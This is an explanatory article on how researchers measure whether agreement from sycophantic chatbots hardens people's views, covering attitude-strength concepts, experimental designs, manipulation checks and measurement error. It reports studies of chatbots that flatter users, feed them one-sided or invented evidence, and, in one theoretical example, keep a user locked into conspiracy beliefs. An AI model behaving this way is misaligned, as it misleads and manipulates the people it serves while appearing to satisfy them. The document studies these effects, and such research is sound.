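# Measuring whether agreement from a chatbot hardens people's views and preferences

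## What it means for a view to harden

A view hardens when it becomes harder to change, even if the position itself stays the same. This can happen to a political opinion, a judgement about who was right in a quarrel, or a preference for one job offer over another. AI chatbots tend to agree with their users, and researchers call the excess of this agreement sycophancy. Someone who tells a chatbot that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre will often read that this is a sensible view with good reasons behind it, and someone who says the opposite will often read much the same. This agreement gives users little reason to switch sides, so a study that looks only for changed minds may well find none, even if their views have hardened.

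People use "strong opinions" to mean how far a person leans to one side, how sure they are, or how well the opinion survives an argument, often without distinguishing among them. Social psychologists separated these properties long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Attitudes, preferences and positions

Social psychologists use *attitude* for a person's overall evaluation of something, such as an issue, a brand or a politician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". A voter can have a negative attitude towards both candidates and still clearly prefer one. A *position* is where a person stands, either as a point on a scale or as a choice. *Persuasion* is a change of position that a message or conversation causes.

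Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, rate their support for a congestion charge from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), and both answer 70. Each then talks to a chatbot about the charge and answers 70 again. They then read the same short argument against it, for example that the charge falls hardest on people who work night shifts and have no bus home. Anna's rating drops to 60 and Ben's to 68.

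Anna and Ben both score zero on the obvious measure of persuasion, which is the answer after the chat minus the answer before it. They differ only in the last answer, where one moves ten points and the other moves two. This is a difference in *resistance*, which is how little a position moves when the person meets a standard counterargument.

The chatbot may not have hardened Ben's view, since he may have been stubborn about traffic policy all along. Hardening is a change in resistance, so we would need to compare Ben's response with how he would have responded without the chat, which nobody can observe. Giving him the argument both before and after the chat wouldn't solve this, because by the second reading he may have a reply ready. Researchers instead assign people at random to different chatbots, or to none, and compare how far the argument moves each group on average.

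Resistance also depends on the argument. Ben may dismiss the point about night shifts but change his mind immediately when he sees figures showing that traffic did not fall. Giving everyone the same counterargument lets researchers compare people's resistance to that argument, but the result is weak evidence of how closed-minded they are in general.

### Extremity and certainty

*Extremity* is the distance of a position from the midpoint of its scale, so that 30 and 70 are equally extreme on opposite sides. *Certainty* is how sure the person is of the position. Rucker, Tormala and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, define it as a subjective sense of conviction, or the extent to which people believe their attitude is correct. They describe it as a judgement about a judgement: first comes the evaluation, then the question of whether the evaluation is right. (Some researchers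 also ask how clear people are about what their attitude is, which is a slightly different question.)

Two people can hold equally extreme views with different degrees of certainty, and a single rating can't show that difference. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2015), Tormala imagines two people who both rate an airline 3 out of 10. One may have flown with it many times and disliked every flight, while the other may be relying on a friend's complaint.

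People can become more or less certain of an attitude without changing their position. Rucker and colleagues argue that people judge how certain to be from their impression of the evidence behind the attitude, including whether it seems accurate, complete and relevant, and from how they came to hold on to that attitude. They describe two shoppers who both turn a salesperson down. One answers the pitch easily and leaves thinking "I must really be right!" The other nearly gives in, cannot think of a good reply, and leaves with doubts. Both dislike the product equally, but the next salesperson will probably find the doubter easier to persuade.

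The same review reports that agreement from other people can have a similar effect. Students felt more certain of an opinion after hearing that most of their fellow students shared it. According to the review, this happens because people take a shared conclusion as a sign that the information behind it is accurate. A chatbot's agreement could plausibly work in the same way. If so, the user is making a mistake that the students made to a lesser degree, if at all, because a chatbot that would have agreed with the opposite view has not reached the same conclusion independently.

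A view can also become more extreme without becoming more resistant to change. A third person, Carla, starts at 70, climbs to 85 after the chat, and falls back to 70 after reading about the night shifts. The chat persuaded her to go further in the direction she already leaned, but her view then gave way by 15 points, more than Anna's did. It is unknown whether her view is softer than it was before the chat, but there is no evidence in her scores that it hardened.

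There is a stronger case for linking certainty to resistance. Rucker and colleagues suggest that people who are sure may demand more evidence before they change their minds, look for faults in the other side's case, or stop paying attention to new information. But this tendency has exceptions. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008), in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, found that raising certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and ambivalent attitudes less resistant. They explain this by proposing that certainty amplifies whatever effects an attitude already has. For example, someone who thinks the congestion charge would clean the air but also hurt poor workers, and who becomes surer of that mixed view, also becomes surer that the other side has a point.

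People who are confident that they can defend their views can also be easier to persuade. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Albarracín and Karan, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people with more of this confidence were less inclined to pick articles supporting their own side and more likely to change their attitudes. They seem to have felt safe enough to read opposing articles. A researcher who had measured only their confidence might have expected their attitudes to change less.

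### Attitude strength

The idea behind much of this is *attitude strength*. It arose because people's attitudes often predicted their behaviour poorly. Someone could favour protecting the environment and never recycle a box. Psychologists began to suspect that some attitudes have more influence than others, and in 1995 Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty proposed a definition that many have since adopted. They defined a strong attitude as one that is durable, meaning it lasts and resists attack, and that has impact, meaning it influences how the person thinks about new information and guides what the person does.

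All four of these are consequences that a researcher can test. Certainty, extremity and importance tend to accompany strong attitudes and are useful for predicting them, but studies usually measure them through participants' self-reports.

| Feature of an attitude | How a study gets at it | What kind of evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Ask for the position again weeks or months later | Consequence |
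| Resistance | Present a counterargument and record the movement | Consequence |
| Influence on thought | Observe how the person judges new information | Consequence |
| Influence on action | Observe what the person chooses or does | Consequence |
| Certainty | Ask how sure the person is | Self-reported correlate |
| Importance | Ask how much the issue matters to the person | Self-reported correlate |
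| Extremity | Calculate it from the position the person reports | Correlate that rests on a self-report |

A participant who ticks "extremely certain" has told the researcher how the view feels from the inside. That is worth knowing, but whether the view will survive an argument remains to be seen. (The consequences are not wholly free of self-report either. Anna and Ben reported their own movement. The difference is that they did so after something had pushed against the view.)

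The consequences need not occur together. Rucker and colleagues separate persistence from resistance, since an attitude may last for a long time only because nobody attacks it, and then "crumble once challenged". If Ben were still at 70 six months later, it might be only because he hadn't met a single opponent of the charge.

Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) take the criticism further. They accept that strong attitudes share some general qualities, but argue that attitude strength is an umbrella term for several separable outcomes, which have different causes and arise through different psychological processes. If they are right, a chatbot cannot raise attitude strength as a single quantity. A study that averaged certainty, extremity and persistence into one index could miss the effect of a chatbot that raised one and lowered another, and even a clear rise in the index would not show which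 of them had changed.

Hardening is a narrower idea than strength because it concerns only how difficult a view is to change. This is mostly an advantage, since a counterargument tests that difficulty more directly than any question about feelings can. But the narrower idea leaves out some effects. If a chatbot got people to act on their opinions more often but left those opinions just as open to argument, it would have strengthened them in one of Krosnick and Petty's senses without hardening them.

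### When a firmer view is the right response

People who have heard good evidence should be more certain than people who have not, and a weak objection should move them less. Rising certainty and resistance are therefore not faults in themselves.

Anna and Ben can show this with a little arithmetic. Suppose that their positions are nothing more than averages of reports from cities that have tried the charge, with each report scoring the results from 0 to 100. Anna has heard 4 reports and Ben has heard 24, and in both cases the average is 70. Then both hear about a city where the charge went badly and scored 20, and they give this report the same weight as any other:

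- Anna's new average is (4 × 70 + 20) / 5 = 60.
- Ben's new average is (24 × 70 + 20) / 25 = 68.

These are the same ten and two points as before, and Ben has done nothing wrong. He knows more than Anna, so one bad report should count for less. If he got 20 of his reports from the chatbot, and they were accurate and independent of one another, then he learned something from the chat. His view became harder to change because he had more evidence for it, which is *justified learning*.

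Now suppose instead that those 20 "reports" were only the chatbot restating Ben's own opinion. He still has 4 real reports and should drop to 60, but he counts 24 and drops only to 68. The study could record identical numbers in both cases. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows more generally that a reasoner who unknowingly receives evidence sampled from their own hypothesis grows surer of it without getting closer to the truth.

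Researchers need more than a resistance score to distinguish learning from mere hardening. The transcript helps because it shows whether the chatbot supplied anything new and whether it was accurate. It also helps to know what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view. Researchers can also vary the quality of the counterargument. A person who has learned something should dismiss a bad objection but still shift in response to a good one, while resisting both equally looks more like stubbornness. On factual questions, researchers can compare the final answer with the truth. They cannot do this for tastes or for many political disagreements, which makes learning harder to distinguish from mere hardening in those cases.

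The motives behind resistance are just as mixed. Albarracín and Karan sort them into a desire to be accurate, a need to protect one's sense of consistency, and social pressures such as wanting to keep a group's approval or disliking being told what to think. Any of these could produce Ben's two points. Albarracín and Karan also describe people who find that their attitude is already correct, and say these people neither change in response to the message nor resist it. A definition based only on movement still counts them as resistant. Such a definition makes resistance easy to measure, but it also means that a high score should not count as a criticism of the person.

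### Why it matters for AI assistants

Developers commonly judge an assistant by how well it satisfies its users' preferences, which works best if the assistant does not influence those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse mathematically what happens when it does. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob ordinarily wants to see none of them, but once they have convinced him, he always wants to see them. If the system learns Bob's preferences while he is a conspiracy theorist and then optimises for those, its best policy is to keep him one, and to draw him back in if he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has been maintaining. They also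 argue that the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles rewarding a system for the person's final judgement, after any influence has occurred, and they suggest that sycophancy may be one result. This work is theoretical and does not establish that any current assistant locks in anyone's preferences. If one did, its users' satisfaction would be poor evidence that it had served them well.

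## Building the agreeing chatbot and choosing what to compare it with

To test whether agreement hardens views, researchers have to build a chatbot that agrees and choose what to compare it with. Both steps are difficult because a chatbot can agree in several ways, and each could harden a view for a different reason.

Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that he supports the congestion charge. The chatbot might give him one-sided evidence, meaning only arguments and figures that support his view. It might explicitly agree with him, which adds no new facts, but Ben may count it as a second opinion. It might also flatter him by calling him a clear thinker, which could make him trust his own judgement more. Ben also rehearses his view by putting it into words, perhaps several times, and recalling his reasons as he types. This rehearsal happens with any chatbot that discusses the charge, including one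 that argues with him.

If the study's chatbot does all of this at once, the results may show that the combination hardens views, but not which part is responsible. Separating the parts takes more *arms*, or groups of participants that the experiment treats differently. In one arm, the chatbot could present one-sided evidence in a flat tone and never say whether Ben is right. In another, it could say he is right but give him the same balanced evidence everyone else gets. A flattery arm would praise his thinking without endorsing his conclusion. To test rehearsal, another arm could have participants write out their reasons and get no reply. Few studies have the resources to run all of these arms, although Steve Rathje and colleagues have separated facts from validation in work on political attitudes.

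### When the evidence follows the user's guess

The theory is clearest for one-sided evidence. Batista and Griffiths consider a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability from new evidence. The user tells a chatbot what she believes, and the chatbot replies with the kind of evidence she would expect to see if she were right.

In an invented example, a thousand people are each 70% sure that congestion charges reduce traffic, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. If charges work, 80% of the cities that try one will report less traffic, compared with 20%, by luck, if they don't. By Bayes' rule, a favourable report multiplies the odds that charges work by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), and an unfavourable report divides them by 4.

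Suppose that charges do not work. An impartial chatbot that picks five cities at random will typically find one favourable report and four unfavourable ones. Together these divide the user's odds by 4 three times, to 0.036, so although she started out leaning towards the view that charges work, she ends up less than 4% sure that they do.

A sycophantic chatbot picks its reports to match what she said. If she said that charges work, she will typically get four favourable reports and one unfavourable one. Her odds then rise to 2.33 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 149, which makes her more than 99% sure, whether or not charges do work.

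Batista and Griffiths also prove that the average belief across all users does not change if people voice each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. In that case, 700 of the thousand say that charges work and 300 say that they don't. After one report each, 620 people have heard good news and risen to 90%, and 380 have heard bad news and fallen to 37%, so the average is still 70%. If each person sticks to what they said and the reports keep coming, about 700 people end up almost sure that charges work and about 300 almost sure that they don't, which again averages 70%. A study that recorded only the average position would therefore show no effect from the chatbot.

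The proof requires users to believe that the reports are a fair sample, but it doesn't require them to be vain or to prefer good news. A user who knew how the chatbot chose its evidence would learn nothing from it and should stay at 70%. The proof also covers only one way a chatbot can agree with users, since it leaves out praising them and telling them they are right.

### The rule-discovery experiment

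Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In this version the rule was only that all three numbers are even.

Each participant worked for three rounds with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every round, they saw three numbers, stated their guess, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Batista and Griffiths varied the chatbot's instructions, which changed the numbers people saw after the first round.

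| Condition | How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | To break the participant's guess but fit the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about numbers, but told to praise and validate | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | To fit both the participant's guess and the true rule | 8.4% |
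| Default | No special instructions beyond running the task | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed that the rule was "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12 from the confirming chatbot and 2-8-14 from the disconfirming one. Both sequences follow the actual rule, but only the second gives the participant a reason to doubt that guess.

The default chatbot did no better than the one instructed to confirm. Participants found the rule about five times as often with random sequences as with the default chatbot, a difference well beyond chance. Discovery rates did not differ reliably between the confirming and disconfirming conditions, and the default rate was significantly lower than the disconfirming rate only on a one-sided test. Batista and Griffiths report that the default and confirming conditions were statistically equivalent, but their test counted any gap under 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which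 is generous when both rates are below 10%.

The groups differed more in confidence. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and by 56.8 with random sequences, though the last figure is less exact because more people dropped out before the final rating in the random condition (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming condition). The changes in the confirming and random conditions differed by 66 points, but only 9.5 of those points came from people becoming more confident. The rest came from people losing confidence when the numbers did not fit.

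This fits the theory, because confirmation protected people from evidence that would have made them less certain. The result is weaker evidence that confirmation increases certainty. Nobody in the experiment restated a guess three times without seeing new numbers, so some of the 5.4-point rise could have come from repetition alone. Participants could also change their guess between rounds, so the two ratings may refer to different rules. The puzzle took the median participant about five minutes, and little was at stake. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the result would apply to political or social beliefs that people have held for years.

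### Simulated users

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole conversations instead of recruiting people. It aims to explain cases in which users leave long chatbot conversations convinced of something outlandish.

Their simulated user considers a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out giving each answer a 50% chance of being true. In each round she states one answer, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with a probability of 3/5, and replies with one piece of evidence. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence would most strengthen her belief in the answer she just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up. An impartial reply gives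 one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule before the next round.

With these settings, each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user needs twelve more reports on one side than on the other to go from 50% to above 99%. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any did. The rate was clearly higher when a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, and it reached one half when all of them were. In that last case, the conversation contains no information about the world, and the user's first statement determines which answer she comes to believe.

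Invented evidence could mislead people even if it weren't tailored to please them. To separate the effect of invention from that of sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues added a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also led some users to false certainty, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every level they tested.

They then barred the sycophantic chatbot from saying anything false. Fewer users ended up with false beliefs, but the rate still rose with sycophancy. In the model, if vaccines are safe, each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of suggesting they are unsafe, so an impartial chatbot passes on misleading evidence 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that chooses between two pieces has at least one misleading piece 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), and it passes on that true but misleading piece whenever the user has just expressed doubts.

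Warning users also helped. Those who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, and kept estimating how sycophantic it was, were misled far less often. They still did worse than users of an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy became obvious and they discounted it. For these wary users, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only facts was more dangerous than one that lied, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

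A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect, but not how often the effect occurs in real people. This one shows that users can become certain of something false even when they reason carefully and the chatbot says only true things. A researcher who checked only whether the chatbot's claims were true would therefore miss the effect. Chandra and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers arbitrarily, although they report that the broad pattern doesn't depend on them. Their simulated users also never lose interest in the conversation, and have no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult.

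Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoners as an upper bound on how robust we can expect humans to be. This seems too strong, because someone who ignores chatbots or looks things up elsewhere would be safer than an ideal reasoner who takes the chatbot's evidence at face value.

### What each comparison can show

Suppose an experiment has an agreeing chatbot that supports whatever view the participant states. After the chat, the researchers test everyone's resistance with a counterargument that none of the chatbots has mentioned, and ratings in the agreeing group move by 8 points on average. Whether that counts as hardening depends on how far ratings move in the other groups, whose invented results are below.

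| Comparison group | What separates it from the agreeing group | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging chatbot, which questions the user's view | Affirmation in one group, objections in the other | 13 |
| Neutral chatbot, which takes no side | Affirmation, and usually the balance of the arguments | 10 |
| Unprompted model, with no instructions about agreeing | Only the agreement beyond the model's usual level | 8 |
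| Off-topic chat, for example about cooking | Everything that comes from discussing the issue | 8 |
| No-chat control | All effects of the chat, including the time it takes | 8 |

A team that compared the agreeing chatbot only with the challenging one would report that agreement hardens views, because people who talked to the agreeing chatbot moved 5 points less, while a team that used only the no-chat control would report no effect. Comparing all the groups shows that the 5-point gap comes from the challenging chatbot, which made people more open to the argument, and that the agreeing chatbot had little effect.

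People who talked to the neutral chatbot moved 2 points more than people who had no chat, so an even-handed discussion seems to have loosened their views. The agreeing chatbot had no such effect. Perhaps agreement does nothing by itself, and the neutral chatbot's balanced arguments loosened people's views. Or perhaps any discussion of the issue loosens views, and agreement hardened them again by the same amount. An arm that combined the neutral chatbot's arguments with explicit agreement would help to distinguish between these explanations.

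*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a similar pattern with real choices. Making the chatbot more sycophantic had an effect when compared with the ordinary chatbot, but not when compared with no chat.

The no-chat control comes closest to testing for hardening, because it shows how people respond without the chat. But a difference between the two groups can also reflect rehearsal, extra time to think and the novelty of the conversation. To tell whether agreement was the cause, researchers also need a chatbot that discusses the same issue but agrees less. The effects of rehearsal should then largely cancel out if people type about as much in both chatbot groups. They did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where participants wrote an average of 84 words to the ordinary chatbot and 83 to the more sycophantic one.

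Off-topic chat falls in between because it controls for the effects of talking to a chatbot, including any good mood from a friendly exchange, but not for the effects of thinking about the issue. If an agreeing chatbot and an off-topic one produced different results, the cause could still be that people rehearsed their views.

#### Why the unprompted model is a poor zero

Researchers sometimes treat a chatbot with no special instructions as the natural baseline. It is the right comparison for a developer who wants to know whether making a product more sycophantic would do harm, but it still agrees with users to some extent, so it can't serve as a condition without agreement.

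Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under four sets of instructions. They used three collections of questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers, so 50% agreement would be neutral. With no special instructions, the model agreed with the user 72% to 80% of the time. On one collection, it agreed 54.8% of the time when told to be objective, 71.7% with no special instructions, and 89.5% when told to be strongly sycophantic. The model with no special instructions was about as far from the objective version as from the strongly sycophantic one.

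Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Participants became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 3.6% with the unprompted model and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. Strong sycophancy therefore went with fewer losses of confidence than the objective version but more than the unprompted model, which shows how easily a change of baseline can reverse the direction of a result. The percentages don't support strong conclusions about the versions themselves. The difference between the objective and unprompted versions was reliable by itself, but the overall test across the four versions fell just short of significance once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes, and average confidence did not differ.

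### Making a neutral chatbot

If a model leans towards agreement by default, researchers have to make it neutral. An obvious approach is to tell it to be objective in its *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. This only partly worked for Naveed and Fain, whose objective chatbot still validated users in about half of its replies on a test of social situations. Its instructions also told it to point out problems and disagree when appropriate, which makes it similar to a chatbot designed to challenge users. Participants rated it as less respectful than the others, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their prompts changed tone along with agreement. Someone who lost confidence after talking to it may therefore have been responding to its arguments or to its manner.

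In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues used a two-stage method in experiments on personal advice. The model first writes a reply under a system prompt with no instruction about taking sides. A second call to a language model then removes any validating or affirming language, and the participant sees only the edited version. For example, "You're right to be upset, and it might help to talk to her" could become "It might help to talk to her."

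Ibrahim and colleagues built their sycophantic chatbot on the same underlying model, with a single prompt that told it to support the user's views. For the challenging chatbot, they took the neutral chatbot's prompt and added a hidden exchange before the conversation, in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The main comparison was between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects and the researchers wanted to isolate those of affirmation.

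The second stage removes phrases well, but it may not change which arguments the chatbot presents. If the first draft offers Ben three reasons for the congestion charge and one against, deleting "great point" doesn't change that balance. This matters given Batista and Griffiths' results, because a polite, bland chatbot could still be feeding people evidence for what they already think. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted their neutral chatbot to present several perspectives, so a check on it should cover the balance of its arguments as well as its wording.

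Editing also introduces a small difference between the chatbots, because the extra step could make the neutral replies shorter or slower to arrive. Researchers could send the agreeing chatbot's replies through a second call too, with instructions to tidy the text and keep the affirmation.

### Checking what the chatbots did

A model may not behave as its prompt instructs, so studies need a *manipulation check*, which is evidence that the arms differed in the intended way. Ibrahim and colleagues used three: they tested the chatbots on standard questions before the study, had a language model assess a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them.

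#### Asking people

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose in three studies with 877 people. Participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5. The final version has eight items, which fall into three facets:

- *Uncritical Agreement* asks whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points, or questioned the user's assumptions. The last two count in reverse.
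- *Obsequiousness* asks whether it showed excessive flattery, seemed eager to please, or put getting into the user's good graces first.
- *Excitement* asks whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

These facets help show which kind of agreement a chatbot supplied. If two arms are meant to differ only in explicit agreement, they should score differently on Uncritical Agreement and about the same on the other facets. No item measures whether the evidence was one-sided, so the scale can't check that mechanism, which has the clearest theory behind it.

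Rehani and colleagues tested the scale on chatbots instructed to be either agreeable and flattering or challenging. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations; by convention, 0.8 is large. In their second study, the overall difference was 2.32, with 2.17 for Uncritical Agreement, 1.85 for Obsequiousness and 0.46 for Excitement. In the third study, which used new conversations, the differences were smaller but still clear, from 0.5 to 1.57.

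A researcher with a neutral arm shouldn't expect numbers like these, because the low-sycophancy chatbots in those studies challenged their users. Two of the three agreement items are about disagreement and questioning, so a neutral chatbot that never disagrees will score fairly high on agreement without endorsing anything. The raters were also onlookers, and a person who has just been told that their own idea is excellent may miss flattery that a stranger would notice in the transcript.

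Readers who found the chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less, while those who found it more excited tended to trust it more. These are only correlations, but they suggest a risk for experiments. If researchers make the flattery too obvious, participants may stop believing the chatbot and show no hardening, even though a subtler version might have produced some.

Human raters are slow, so Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three separated the sycophantic chatbots from the challenging ones, with overall differences between 4.47 and 5.09. Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do, which is fair for telling the two kinds of chatbot apart but doubtful for scoring the separate facets. Human raters put the chatbots about 0.4 points apart on Excitement, whereas the models put them roughly 2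 points apart on the same five-point scale. An overall impression that a chatbot was sycophantic may have raised the models' scores on every facet. Each model also rated each conversation only once, so the stability of the ratings is unknown.

#### Counting arguments in the transcripts

Researchers have to measure one-sided evidence in the conversations themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann did this for about 10,000 chats, in which people discussed decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. Before making each decision, participants said which way they were leaning.

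The researchers wrote a codebook of 201 considerations, each favouring one direction in one decision. In a decision about how much tedious counting to do for pay, for example, the good hourly rate was a reason to do more and boredom was a reason to do less. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 read each transcript, marked which considerations the chatbot had raised, and added any that the codebook lacked. Research assistants coded a random subset, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's.

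On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. The figure was 77% in the more sycophantic arm, where the prompt told the chatbot to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". So the prompt made the chatbot more one-sided, but the ordinary chatbot already favored the participant's leaning.

A high share of supporting arguments doesn't prove sycophancy, because one side of a question may have more to be said for it. If there are five good arguments for a congestion charge and two against, an impartial chatbot will give mostly arguments for the charge, both to Ben, who supports it, and to somebody who dislikes it. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured how much the user's leaning affected the chance that the chatbot would raise a given consideration. In the ordinary arm, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely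 to raise a consideration when it favoured the user's side, compared with 59 points in the more sycophantic arm.

The participants also influence what the chatbot says. Someone who keeps asking about the benefits of a choice will hear about benefits, even from an impartial chatbot. To deal with this, Conlon and Schwardmann coded the chatbot's first replies to 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of 30 decisions. The ordinary chatbot was one-sided in these replies too, by 23 points, although no participant had steered it.

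Counting treats all considerations as equal, though. A chatbot that gives Ben three weak reasons to support the charge and one very damaging figure against it has a supporting share of 75%, yet he may well become less sure of his view.

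## Measuring extremity and certainty

Once the chatbots behave as intended, researchers have to measure how extreme each participant's view is and how certain they are of it, both before and after the chat. Random error in these scores can make a view seem to change when it hasn't, and participants who start at the end of a scale can't report moving any further in that direction.

### The questions

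For the congestion charge, a position scale might ask people to rate four statements from 0 (disagree completely) to 100 (agree completely):

- Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre at busy times.
- I would vote for a congestion charge where I live.
- A congestion charge does more harm than good.
- Driving into the centre should always be free.

Agreeing with either of the last two statements means opposing the charge, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 100 before averaging all four. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and they would look like supporters if all four favoured the charge.

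Averaging also reduces random error. People often give slightly different numbers when they answer the same question twice in an afternoon, even if nothing has happened in between. If the error in one answer has a standard deviation of 20 points, the error in the average of four answers has a standard deviation of 10, provided the errors are independent.

Certainty needs its own questions, since people with the same position can differ in how sure they are.

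### Two scores for extremity

*Folded extremity*, E = |a − m|, is the distance between a person's position *a* and the midpoint *m* of the scale. The formula folds the scale at its middle, so on a 0–100 scale, 30 and 70 both score 20. Researchers calculate E before and after the chat and take the difference.

The *signed shift* is D = s(a₁ − a₀), where a₀ is the position before the chat and a₁ is the position after it. The sign s is +1 for people who started above the midpoint and −1 for people who started below it. A positive D means someone moved further in the direction they already leaned. For people who start at the midpoint, s is undefined, so researchers must either leave them out or ask which way they would lean if they had to choose.

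For Carla, who went from 70 to 85, both scores rise by 15. But they can move in opposite directions when someone crosses the midpoint. A person who goes from 60 to 30 has changed sides and has a D of −30, yet their E rises from 10 to 20. A chatbot that challenged people's views and converted many of them could therefore increase E, even though it had done the opposite of hardening their views. For this reason, D is usually the better measure.

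D can also mislead if most of the sample is on one side. Suppose a chatbot raises everyone's support for the charge by 5 points. In a sample of 80 supporters and 20 opponents, the average D is (80 × 5 − 20 × 5) / 100 = +3. This looks as if the chatbot pushed people further towards their own sides, but it moved everyone in the same direction. Reporting D separately for each group would reveal this, since it would be +5 for supporters and −5 for opponents.

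### How random error affects the scores

If a person's true position is exactly at the midpoint, and the error in their score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, they will score above 50 about half the time and below it the other half. These errors cancel out in the average position, but both add to E because it measures distance from the middle in either direction. E therefore averages 10 × √(2/π), or about 8 points, for someone with no leaning.

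D has a different problem, because researchers normally use the first answer both to decide which side someone is on and to measure how far they moved. If error puts our undecided person's first answer at 58, they count as a supporter. Their second answer has a fresh error, so on average it is back at 50, which gives a D of −8. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

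The table gives the average scores for people whose true positions do not change, with the same error as before.

| True distance from the midpoint | Average E, before or after | Average D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | −8.0 |
| 5 | 9.0 | −7.0 |
| 10 | 11.7 | −4.8 |
| 20 | 20.2 | −1.1 |
| 30 | 30.0 | −0.1 |

For a true distance *d* and an error with standard deviation σ, the average D is −σ√(2/π) × exp(−d²/2σ²). Error therefore shifts the average most for people near the middle and very little for those with strong leanings.

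If the error stays the same size, it raises E by the same amount before and after the chat, so the average change in E is zero. But the size of the error may change. If a long conversation tires people and they answer more carelessly, the error's standard deviation might grow from 10 to 12, which would raise the average E of people at the midpoint from 8.0 to 9.6. If people answer more carefully the second time, their average E would fall.

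Better scales shrink all these errors, but only if researchers average the answers before folding them. If they fold each answer first, the errors no longer cancel, and four questions are no better than one. For D, researchers can also determine each person's side from a separate answer, such as one in a screening survey a week earlier. The drift disappears if that answer's error is unrelated to the errors in a₀ and a₁.

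### What a control arm can fix

Random assignment gives every arm about the same mix of people, so D should drift by about the same amount in each. Suppose the average D is −3.0 in the control arm and −0.5 in the agreeing arm. The chatbot left people 2.5 points further towards their own side than they would otherwise have been, although someone who saw only the agreeing arm would conclude that it had made them slightly more moderate. A control arm also accounts for the effects of answering the same questions twice and of any news about congestion charges that breaks during the study.

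It cannot correct for the chatbot's effect on how carefully people answer. If they answer more carelessly after one kind of chat than after another, E will differ between the arms even if their views do not. The arms also stop being comparable if people who dislike being challenged leave before the final questions.

A control arm also cannot recover real changes that the scores have missed. Given the error used in the table, someone who is truly 5 points above the midpoint will report a position below it 31% of the time. The researcher then records the wrong side and counts any real movement towards support as negative. If the agreeing chatbot moved people who start at this true position 5 points further from the midpoint, their average D would differ from the control arm's by only 1.9 points.

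People who start at the top of the scale can't give a higher answer, even if their support grows. Suppose that before the chat, 40 of 100 participants answer 100, the maximum, and the other 60 answer 80. If an agreeing chatbot strengthened everyone's support by 5 points, only the 60 who started at 80 could give a higher answer, so the average would rise by 3. If a challenging chatbot weakened everyone's support by 5 points, the average would fall by the full 5. A researcher might then conclude that challenge is more powerful than agreement, when the difference comes entirely from this *ceiling effect*.

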